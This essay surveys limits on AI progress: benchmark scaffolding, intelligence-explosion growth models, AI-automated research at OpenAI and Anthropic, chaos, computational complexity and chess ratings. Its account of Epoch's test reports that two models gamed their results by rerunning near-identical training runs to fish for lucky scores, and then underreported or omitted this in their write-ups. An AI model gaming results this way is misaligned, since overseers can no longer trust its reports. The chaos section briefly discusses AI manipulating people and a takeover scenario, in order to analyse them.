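Scores also depend on the software around a model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle worlds whose rules the player has to discover, and needed about half as many actions per level as people did. But Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model used OpenAI's own software layer, and that it scored 62.7 percent with the test's standard software. The test's organisers added that even a perfect score would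 not prove general intelligence, because their puzzles are closed worlds with fixed rules. Two months earlier, Epoch found a related gap with a complex board game, which suggested that AI struggles to learn from experience, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### How much room is left above people

Kelly's question about the maximum has an answer for mathematics, but most problems in life are not mathematical. Sotala approaches the general question by asking what human experts know. He describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect, in a room that was hotter and quieter than it should have been. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed as soon as they had left. The real fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He had seen enough kitchen fires to notice that this one was different,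 but he couldn't say why.

On this account, expertise is mostly a large stock of patterns that people build up through practice and feedback. An AI could learn from records of more fires than any firefighter could attend, if those records included the heat and the noise.

Sotala also cites the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions whose experts perform well or badly. Weather forecasters, chess masters and accountants perform well, while stock brokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. In some of the latter fields, experienced people are hardly better than novices. The ceiling there may be low, and perhaps nobody can predict share prices much better than a broker does. Or the ceiling may be high, and experts fall short of it because they seldom find out whether they were right. A parole officer may never hear what became of most of the prisoners she released.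 An AI that compared a million parole decisions with later arrests could learn patterns that she never sees, though no record could show what the prisoners who stayed inside would have done.

Sotala concludes that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence despite real limits to prediction. That seems right, but a substantial improvement could matter a great deal in one profession and hardly at all in another.

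Genewein and colleagues think the range of machine intelligence extends far beyond the human level. Its theoretical end point is an agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. No real computer could run such an agent, so this ceiling doesn't show where actual machines will stop. Genewein and colleagues expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve eventually, because every finite system runs into frictions. They do not know where those frictions will start, and consider it possible that current methods will reach their natural limits by 2030.

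Past growth says surprisingly little about where such a curve will flatten. Imagine two technologies that both start at 1 and at first almost double every year. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000:

ability after *t* years = L ÷ (1 + (L − 1) × 2^(−*t*)), where L is the ceiling

After three years, the first curve is at 7.5 and the second at 7.9, too close to tell apart given the usual measurement error. After ten years, they are at 91 and 506. A straight line like Epoch's is no more informative about a ceiling, because the middle of an S-curve also looks straight.

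A pause in progress is just as hard to interpret. GPT-4 set the record on Epoch's index in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. In February 2024, a year of data would have supported the claim that AI had reached a ceiling. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and progress became more than twice as fast. A new method can raise a limit that did hold for the old one, and a curve fitted to the old method's results won't predict that change.

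The alternative is to look for whatever might stop progress, as METR did at Anthropic in October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of its report, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next twelve months. METR had changed its mind about those bottlenecks several times during the work, and most of the evidence is secret. There is therefore a fair case that no ceiling is close, but only for a period of about a year.

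A ceiling would also not stop AI from spreading. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a fixed piece of AI work gets at least four times cheaper every year. If that continued, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years. Even if AI never got better than the best systems of 2026, by 2034 a small laboratory or a criminal gang could afford to use those systems on a scale that only the richest companies can afford now.

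## Whether AI that improves AI will speed up or slow down

People have so far supplied most of the ideas behind each new AI model. Good argued that machines would take over this work and that each improvement would then speed up the next, leading to an intelligence explosion. But researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, and later ones take more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which grows faster, the skill of the researchers or the difficulty of the problems.

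### A model of the race

Two equations are enough to describe this race. A is the ability of the AI systems that do the research, and R is the total amount of research so far:

dR/dt = c × A

A = R^r

In the first equation, more capable AI does research faster, and the constant c sets the pace. The second equation describes how research makes AI more capable, and r measures the return on that research.

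To double ability, the total amount of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But AI that has doubled in ability also works twice as fast. The time for each doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2:

r = 0.7: 2.69 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.35, so each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last

r = 1.2: 1.78 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.89, so each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the last

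Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year in both cases. After ten doublings, ability has grown about a thousandfold, and the two cases look very different.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Research needed for each doubling | 2.69 times the last | 1.78 times the last |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 14.5 years | 4 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 53 years | 6.3 years |

When r is 1.2, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to only about nine years. In the model, ability therefore becomes infinite after about nine years.

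Research problems get harder whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. An intelligence explosion requires only that each doubling of AI capability takes less than twice as much research as the last, because the AI systems doing the research have become twice as good in the meantime. To rule out an explosion, a sceptic therefore has to show not only that new ideas are getting harder to find, but that each doubling takes at least twice as much research as the last.

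These equations treat research as if it were all thinking. They leave out the computing power that researchers need to test their ideas, the time that experiments take and any physical limit on ability. Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky used in 2022 and who now works at METR, adds the computing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, so that four times as much labour only doubles the pace. If the computing stayed fixed, each doubling in the r = 1.2 case would take

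1.78 ÷ √2 ≈ 1.26

times as long as the last, and the explosion would turn into a slowdown. Only an r above 2 would still run away. Fixed computing is too harsh an assumption, because companies buy more chips every year and better training methods make experiments cheaper. But it shows how much the answer can depend on chips as well as ideas.

### Limits that could stop it early

Equations like these also assume that AI improves continuously. In practice it improves in steps, because someone has to train and test each new AI before it can help design the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time each step takes the "generation time", and proves that ability can pass every limit by some fixed date only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. The size of each improvement matters much less. An AI that became a billion times better every year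 would still have finite ability on any given date.

Ord illustrates this with an example from Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist who wrote about such explosions in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if designing and manufacturing a new chip always took at least three months, the doublings would stop getting shorter at the fourth. Speed would then never become infinite, but it would still double every three months, or grow sixteenfold a year.

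Ord thinks a minimum generation time of this kind is very likely. An AI can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but designing better initial training for a model takes months, and designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines can take decades. Quick loops like the first improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements soon if the rest stays the same. He thinks a plausible explosion would begin at the human pace, speed up as AI took over the research, settle into much faster but steady exponential growth, and then level off.

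AI self-improvement could level off for several reasons. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, could lose an unfair game, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system. Before any AI reasoned that well, it might use up the energy and materials available in the solar system. The best possible silicon chip may still be far worse than physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on. Training data may lack knowledge that people have never put into words. The first AI in the chain may also not be good enough to get very far.

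These limits could stop different explosions at very different levels. Ord's list gives even someone who expects an explosion reasons to doubt that it would continue all the way to the limits of intelligence itself. Some writers tacitly assume that it would, and so treat the resulting AI as perfectly rational or all-knowing.

Many recent models let A stand for how efficiently AI uses computing power, because nobody agrees on how to measure intelligence. An explosion in efficiency would let a company run many more AI researchers on the same chips, but they would not be any more intelligent. Ord treats this as a lower bound, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

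Some measures can even reach infinity without implying extraordinary intelligence. A child who learns to play noughts and crosses perfectly stops losing, so the average number of games between losses becomes infinite, but the child's other abilities are still those of a child. Ord makes the same point about METR's "time horizon", a popular measure based on the length of tasks AI can complete. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test but could still be bad at everything else.

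### What AI did for AI research in 2026

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether AI can do the research alone. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics chips, without internet access, and asked them to invent a new way to improve a model after its initial training. For comparison, Epoch used a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

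On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even that smaller gain seems to have come from Sol's prior knowledge of older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs, so that luck would sometimes make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

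Two newer models had probably seen the human method in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, while Fable 5.1 tried to use it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so AI had trouble both thinking of a good idea and carrying one out. However, Epoch compared the models with only one invention, and a different one might have suited them better. Epoch also tested the models without human help, whereas AI companies mostly use AI alongside people.

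Company figures show more progress. According to OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration*, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. They did better at monitoring training runs (79 percent) than at writing code for the systems that serve models to users (25 percent). Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over.

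People still supplied most of the ideas. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes a survey whose results appear in *Research acceleration*. Researchers who worked on the later stages of training and on safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor. Some who worked on initial training had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. To keep such agents for three months, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team's staff, but only 30 percent of its computing power. This fits Cotra's view that chips are a serious constraint.

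METR went further and tried to measure the total effect at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw training records and internal test scores, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 members of staff. In return, Anthropic could remove any private information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

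Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the main results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting people rather than replacing them.

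METR's overall estimate was less precise, at about double the earlier pace and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times that pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two reasons why this may be too high. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. METR also warned that the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

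The acceleration was much less obvious at OpenAI. By its own version of the index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17 percent faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The two companies use different periods and baselines, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

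### One speed-up or a chain of them

Even a confirmed doubling at Anthropic would not show that an explosion had begun, because adding AI to an entirely human workforce should speed up research whether r is 0.7 or 1.2. The gain then grows if r is 1.2, but harder problems gradually use it up if r is 0.7. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited period can settle which kind of growth is under way unless one already knows the form of the equation. Rough data are especially unhelpful if the true value of r is close to the borderline.

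Cotra finds the doubling alarming because of how much AI must have helped to produce it. Progress comes from better methods and more computing. The computing had not started growing faster, so the methods must have improved two to three times as fast as before. Under Cotra's assumption about experiments, this took roughly four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²). Ideas had also become harder to find, which raises the figure to about ten. She writes that if the effect keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

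Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's figure. METR considered those polls very weak evidence. Cotra had not seen the unredacted report either, and she calls her estimate very uncertain.

Her estimate also gives sceptics some support. If ten times as much labour only doubled the pace of progress, a shortage of computing and harder problems cancelled out most of the extra work. By the same square-root rule, another tenfold increase would make methods improve about three times as fast at best, and less if ideas kept getting harder to find. An explosion could still happen, but only if AI kept adding labour at an enormous rate.

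The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas think an explosion is unlikely. The economist Noah Smith summarises their work in his newsletter, Noahpinion. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of AI that improves AI, and conclude that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. Both findings fit an r of 0.7. But the cost of each doubling also rises when r is 1.2, so rising costs alone can't rule out an explosion. That depends on whether each doubling costs more or less than twice as much as the one before. Spending is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because companies competing for the same chips and researchers push up the price of both.

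In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam estimated in September 2026 that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argued that AI could automate only short stretches of research, that returns were diminishing, that further acceleration would take exponentially more chips and money, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress.

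METR published its report less than six weeks later, and the last of these arguments no longer holds for Anthropic. The first is also weakening, because OpenAI's success rate on longer tasks almost tripled in seven months. The arguments about diminishing returns and resources have held up better, because neither METR's report nor OpenAI's shows that the gains will keep leading to further gains. Naam still expects very fast progress and says he could be wrong, because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

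In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October), Naam argues that agents working in parallel solve many problems sooner but help much less with harder ones, and that the gains may stop altogether. This would seriously hinder an explosion in efficiency, which mostly produces more copies of the same AI. The two equations above assume that doubling labour doubles research, but Naam's evidence suggests that it does not. He admits that there is little experimental data. A possible counterexample is OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents.

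That solution is one reason the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the opposite. In a November 2026 essay that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI research is surprisingly similar to the mathematics AI is already good at. Both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and both produce checkable results. Patel writes that in every domain where AI can practise thousands of times with checkable answers, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.

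Patel also expects automated researchers to work about ten times as fast as people and never to stop. A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them:

10 × 168 ÷ 40 = 42

Patel rounds this to 50 times as much work a week. On Cotra's assumption about experiments, 50 times the labour with the same computing power would fit about seven years of progress on methods into one.

Some parts of AI research look like mathematics. Anthropic regularly asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code* (2026), the best speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Running and timing the code gives the model fast and fairly reliable feedback.

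New training methods are harder to test than proofs. Lean gives the same result every time it checks a given proof, but in Epoch's test, the score the models were trying to improve varied by chance, and they used that to make failed methods look successful. Each attempt also took time on expensive chips. Both difficulties may be temporary. A company can repeat a promising experiment to see whether the gain was luck, and AI may learn to choose better experiments. But that takes more computing power, so Patel's comparison is more convincing for writing code than for AI research as a whole.

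### Whether the explosion is the right thing to argue about

Smith thinks it may not matter much whether AI progress accelerates into an explosion. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple arithmetic to solving problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, and people do not call that an explosion. If progress continues at its present rate, he expects AI to outdo people in most domains within a fairly small number of years. He finds it unclear why an explosion would be more dangerous than this, or how anyone would tell the two apart.

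Smith also doesn't think people could do much about an explosion if one is possible. If an explosion starts when AI reaches some level of ability, ordinary progress will eventually get it there. Slowing progress by half might move the date from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith, like Vinge in 1993, doubts that competing countries would agree to one. He expects human research on alignment to fall behind as soon as an explosion begins.

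He is right that AI doesn't need an explosion to become better than people. But faster improvement leaves people less time to notice and correct their mistakes. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his response to METR that the rate of acceleration determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his response.

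This reply holds even without a runaway. Ord points out that if AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring as much progress as ten years at the human pace. If a company needed six months to find and fix a dangerous flaw, AI would gain 7 points on Epoch's index in that time at a rate of 14 points a year. At ten times that rate it would gain 70 points, almost twice the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, and the model the company had fixed would be long out of date.

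AI might also speed up the work of fixing problems, since it can do safety research. It would speed up courts, elections and parliaments less, because they have to wait for people to act. Ord adds that faster progress would mean bigger jumps in capability between successive models, so people might never use the moderately dangerous model whose failures would have warned them about its successor. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would also have a much larger lead in capability.

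OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026 shows that a developer can increase its safety work in a short time. The amount of work its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September, and grew noticeably faster after the attack. If AI progress were ten times faster, the two months from July to September would have brought twenty months' worth of new ability before the extra work had properly begun.

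## What chaos and computational complexity put out of reach

Some limits would apply to an AI however intelligent it became. Ord's list of things that could end an intelligence explosion includes chaotic systems, which even a perfect reasoner might be unable to predict. Other answers may be out of reach because there is no shortcut to computing them, or because the computation needed grows too fast as the problem gets bigger. Some of these limits are proven, but others are unproven conjectures, and AI refuted a famous one in October 2026.

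### Errors that grow

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially into large errors in predicting the future. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. A forecaster whose measurements are a thousand times more exact starts with a thousandth of the error, but about ten doublings use up the whole advantage, because 2^10 = 1,024:

extra foresight = 2 days × log₂(1,000) ≈ 20 days

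Measurements a million times more exact would extend the forecast by about 40 days, and measurements a billion times more exact by about 60. Each thousandfold improvement adds the same 20 days, though it is usually much harder to achieve than the last. An intelligent forecaster might design better instruments and get more out of their readings, but could not change how fast the errors double.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that a real mind has to start from approximate measurements, however much computing power it has. In a chaotic system, those measurements soon stop giving even an approximate forecast. For the weather, this happens after about ten days. The paper is replying to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined a mind that could foresee everything because it knew every force and position in nature.

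Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works out the numbers for a simplified pinball table. A ball bounces without friction among three round bumpers, which have a radius of 2 cm and stand 5 cm apart. Two balls on almost the same path hit a bumper's curved side at slightly different angles, so the gap between their paths grows at least fivefold (2 × 5 ÷ 2) by the next bumper. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from usefully placing a ball more exactly than about the width of an atom, or 10^−10 metres. After 12 bounces, that error has become

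10^−10 m × 5^12 ≈ 0.024 m, or 2.4 cm

This is more than the radius of a bumper, so if one ball hits the middle of the bumper, the other misses it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces. By the same arithmetic, a player who can aim only to within a tenth of a millimetre can't predict the path beyond three or four bounces. Aiming a million times more precisely adds fewer than nine.

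### Steering instead of predicting

Some people are still very good at pinball. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and send it up ramps where they can predict its path, which keeps it away from the bumpers. But he thinks there is a limit to how well anyone can play, because players can't plan for consistently good results when they can't predict the ball's path.

Readers of the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* thought Heninger's own example refuted him. One quotes the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who says that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they get tired. The readers have the stronger argument. Heninger's calculation is correct for a ball that nobody touches, but it is weak evidence about how many points a player can score.

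An agent can also control a chaotic system without seeing far ahead, as long as it can keep correcting it. Suppose a camera and a magnet correct the ball's course after every bounce, to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error grows to half a millimetre by the next bumper, but the next correction reduces it to a tenth again, so even after a thousand bounces it is no more than half a millimetre. A commenter on Heninger's essay gives the example of experimental fusion reactors, whose hot plasma would disperse in milliseconds if fast control systems did not hold it in place. Those systems are not very intelligent. The commenter argues that fast control, good prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another.

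*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, another reply to such arguments, argues that if chaos made planning impossible, people could not plan either. People can plan because they have found many regularities in the world, so the argument would work against AI only if people had already found nearly all the useful ones. Nobody has shown that they have, and it would be odd to believe this while expecting science to keep advancing.

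Steering a chaotic system requires continued contact with it. As a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out, the system stops doing what its controller wants once that contact is lost. Other agents who can react faster may also cancel out a small push. This rules out some of the more extravagant stories about AI, including one that AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) calls ridiculous. In that story, an AI in a locked room makes a remark that changes someone's tone of voice in a later conversation, which sets off a chain of events that ends in factories able to kill everyone. No mind could foresee such a chain, but an AI that could send messages for months and read the replies would not need to. Chaos therefore makes an AI's plans depend more on its access to the world.

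AI Impacts applies the same reasoning to manipulation. Neurons can behave chaotically, and errors in predicting them can become large in less than a second. If this chaos affects what people do, an AI could not find a speech that works on someone by testing a thousand speeches on a perfect copy of their brain. But manipulators don't need such a copy. A fraudster can send the same email to a thousand people and concentrate on those who answer, without predicting who they will be. AI Impacts acknowledges that people might be controllable even if they are not predictable.

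### Processes with no shortcut

An astronomer can work out the date of an eclipse in 2090 without simulating every day until then. Stephen Wolfram argues that many processes allow no such shortcut, so the only way to learn the result is to go through every step. He calls this computational irreducibility, and Ball relies on it when he says nobody could forecast the rivers of a newly wet planet.

Wolfram's best-known examples are rows of black and white cells, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's colour based on the cells just above it. Under Rule 90, starting from a single black cell, a short formula gives the colour of any cell in the millionth row without the need to compute the rows above it. Rule 30 looks no more complicated, but its pattern seems random. Nobody had found a similar shortcut for its middle column by 2019, when Wolfram offered $10,000 to anyone who could settle whether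 one exists.

A theorem from the 1960s shows that some problems have no shortcut. For practically any number of steps, there are problems that a computer can solve in that many steps but not in far fewer. It is conjecture whether predicting a river, a cell or an economy is such a problem. As evidence, people usually cite the fact that nobody has found a shortcut, but one may still exist.

Irreducibility also fixes how many steps a process takes, but not how fast a computer can run them. A laptop can run Rule 30 much faster than anyone can draw it. If a computer can simulate a process faster than it happens in nature, it can produce a forecast in time without a shortcut. Ball's claim that no calculation could finish before the events therefore needs another assumption, such as that the planet has too much detail to simulate or that nobody can measure its starting state well enough. Both are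 plausible if he wants to predict the exact position of every river.

People rarely need that much detail. An engineer can find the pressure in a tyre without tracking individual air molecules, and someone building a dam needs to know how bad a flood to expect in a century, not whether it will rain on a particular day. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when individual events are not, and that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding them. In harder cases, the statistics themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started; for example, a shift in climate would cause trouble for the dam builder.

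Good statistics also require the right observations. Take the election polls that Dominitz and Manski discuss, which fewer than 2 percent of people answer. If exactly 2 percent answered and 55 percent of those favoured a candidate, the candidate's true support could be anywhere between these two figures:

lowest: 0.02 × 0.55 = 1.1 percent

highest: 1.1 + 98 = 99.1 percent

The range stays 98 points wide no matter how many people the pollster contacts. About 67 percent of households answered the official American household survey in July 2025, and even that response rate would leave a range of about 33 points on a yes-or-no question. Pollsters narrow the range by assuming that people who don't answer resemble those who do. An AI would also need an assumption or other data to narrow it.

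### Problems that outgrow the computer

Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is 3-SAT. The solver gets a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", each involving at most three variables that can be true or false, and has to find values that satisfy all of them. Checking a proposed answer is quick. Finding one by trying every combination is not, because each extra variable doubles the work:

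100 variables: 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^30 combinations

A computer that tried a billion billion combinations a second would need about 40,000 years. One a thousand times faster could handle only ten more variables in the same time. As with chaos, multiplying the resources only adds a little to the result.

A better method can help much more than a faster machine. The best methods known before 2026 multiply the work by about 1.31, instead of 2, for each extra variable. For 100 variables, they need roughly 500 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. But with 1,000 variables, the worst cases would take more steps than there are atoms in the visible universe.

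Some critics of AI risk conclude that even a very intelligent AI would soon be unable to improve itself further. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes an early version of this argument by Naam. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could design one only √2 times as intelligent as them, or about 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could match its own intelligence by copying itself. That defeats Naam's example but leaves open how difficult further improvements would be.

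Gwern objects more broadly that the hardness results usually concern the worst case and the exact best answer. Real problems tend to be easier. Software routinely solves 3-SAT problems with more than a million variables when they come from practical tasks such as planning. Researchers have also found the shortest possible route through 85,900 cities, although the route problem is just as hard in theory. Larger problems become manageable when an approximate answer is enough. By 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 of the world's cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible.

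An agent can also change the problem. If a warehouse robot has trouble finding its way around, the owner can put barcodes on the floor. Gwern notes that America's National Security Agency often reads encrypted messages without solving the mathematical problem that protects them. It can steal the key, or intercept a computer in the post and tamper with it.

Gwern adds that a small advantage can decide a contest. Suppose a shipping company makes a profit of $3 on every $100 of revenue. If better planning cut its costs by 2 percent, from $97 to about $95, its profit would rise by almost two-thirds, and it could undercut its rivals.

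These objections are good reasons to reject the idea that complexity makes AI harmless. But Gwern's example of the world's cities also shows that some problems leave a superintelligence little room to improve. If people had already come within 0.05 percent of the best route by 2007, a superintelligence could improve on it by at most 0.05 percent. The shipping company could not save 2 percent through better routes, and would have to look in messier parts of the business, such as late deliveries and badly loaded ships, where nobody knows how close people are to the best result.

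### An assumption that fell

In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that the work of solving 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case, whatever method anyone uses. Hundreds of studies relied on it to argue that other problems were hard too. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that AI had refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the time the new methods take for *n* variables, where *c* is a constant:

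2^(c × *n* × log log *n* ÷ √log *n*)

As *n* grows, √log *n* increases faster than log log *n*, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of *n*, which the hypothesis rules out.

Not all experts had believed the hypothesis. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Ryan Williams of MIT, a well-known sceptic, says he felt vindicated. Impagliazzo says he would have preferred a human to find the answer, and expects almost no one outside the field to be affected immediately.

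Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates how large a problem must be before Anthropic's method beats the older ones. Even after several improvements, the estimate for general 3-SAT is about 2^8,600,000,000 variables. Majdoddin also proves that no method built in the same way could beat the older ones below about 2^6,000 variables, while the visible universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. OpenAI's method needs even larger problems than Anthropic's. These methods refuted the supposed limit but don't let anyone solve a practical problem faster, which supports Gwern's point that complexity theory reveals little about actual running times.

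In theory, the refutation removed other limits. One concerned Cluster Editing, the problem of sorting a network into separate groups by adding or deleting as few links as possible. Researchers had used the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with the number of changes. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) proves that it need not. Many other limits still hold almost unchanged under a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which Brunner and colleagues recommend. Under that hypothesis, the exponent cannot shrink from *n* to *n*^0.99, or to any other fixed power of *n* below 1. The new methods don't contradict it, but it is also an assumption.

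Within a month, AI had also proved some permanent limits. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a proof by OpenAI that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. People had reached an exponent of about 2.37 after decades of work, so this is a rare case in which we can measure how far they were from a limit. For grids with a million rows, their method would take about five times as many operations as the minimum, ignoring fixed overheads, which can matter more in practice.

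The most famous question of this kind, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as a Sudoku, is also quick to solve. "Quick" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The question was still open in late November 2026, according to Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026). Most researchers suspect the answer is no, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). If they are right, no AI will ever have a quick method that works for all such problems. Even if they are wrong, the method could be too slow to use, because *n*^100 steps for a problem of size *n* still count as quick in theory. A cryptographer told Axios that a proof that P equals NP would make almost all encryption breakable in theory, but not necessarily in practice.

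### Limits against nature and limits against people

If an AI tried to forecast a chaotic system exactly, or to solve every hard puzzle quickly, theorems about what is possible would limit it as much as they limit people. But an AI competing with people only needs to do better than they do, as Lermen told Ball. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without efficiently solving every hard problem, because they would just need better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us.

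AI Impacts thinks chaos makes the gap between people and a superintelligence smaller than one might expect. But it doubts Barak and Edelman's suggestion that people with AI advisers could compete effectively with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that chaos does not make unpredictable.

Encryption is an exception, because defenders choose a problem that is meant to be hard. Someone with the key can read a message quickly, but an attacker without it may face a hopeless search, however intelligent it is. This protection rests on unproven assumptions about how hard the problem is, and it doesn't stop an attacker who steals the key.

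A large enough head start can also outweigh intelligence. One of Heninger's readers points out that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average person given enough extra stones at the start, if it could only make legal moves. Another reader replies that people who aren't worried about AI are trying to give it as many stones as they can.

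## How much extra ability buys in chess, forecasting, weather and persuasion

With a big enough head start, a weaker chess player beats a stronger one, and chess players have measured how big it has to be. Chess ratings also convert a difference in skill into an expected result, so chess is the easiest place to see how much extra ability helps. Political predictions, weather forecasts and persuasive arguments are harder to score, but by late 2026 researchers had measured how well AI does at all three.

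### Chess

Chess players compare their strength by Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Lead in rating points | Expected score | Points won for each point lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 10 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 | 1,000 |

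In chess, the first 400 points of rating lead raise a player's expected score by 0.41. The next 400 raise it by 0.08, and the 400 after that by less than 0.01. A player who already scores 99 percent against an opponent can gain almost nothing more against that opponent by improving.

The computer scientist Ed Felten used chess ratings in 2018 to question Good's intelligence explosion. In a post on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, he pointed out that the ratings of chess programs had risen in an almost straight line for more than thirty years. Over the same period, computing power had grown exponentially and the programs' algorithms had improved at a similar rate. If designing machines is like playing chess, then exponentially more intelligent designers would improve their successors only at a steady pace. Felten expressed this as an equation in which the growth of intelligence,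 I, depends on its logarithm:

dI/dt ∝ log I, so I grows roughly like t × log t

That is barely faster than linear growth. Felten thought it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he didn't claim to know it, and concluded that people who predict an explosion have to explain why it doesn't.

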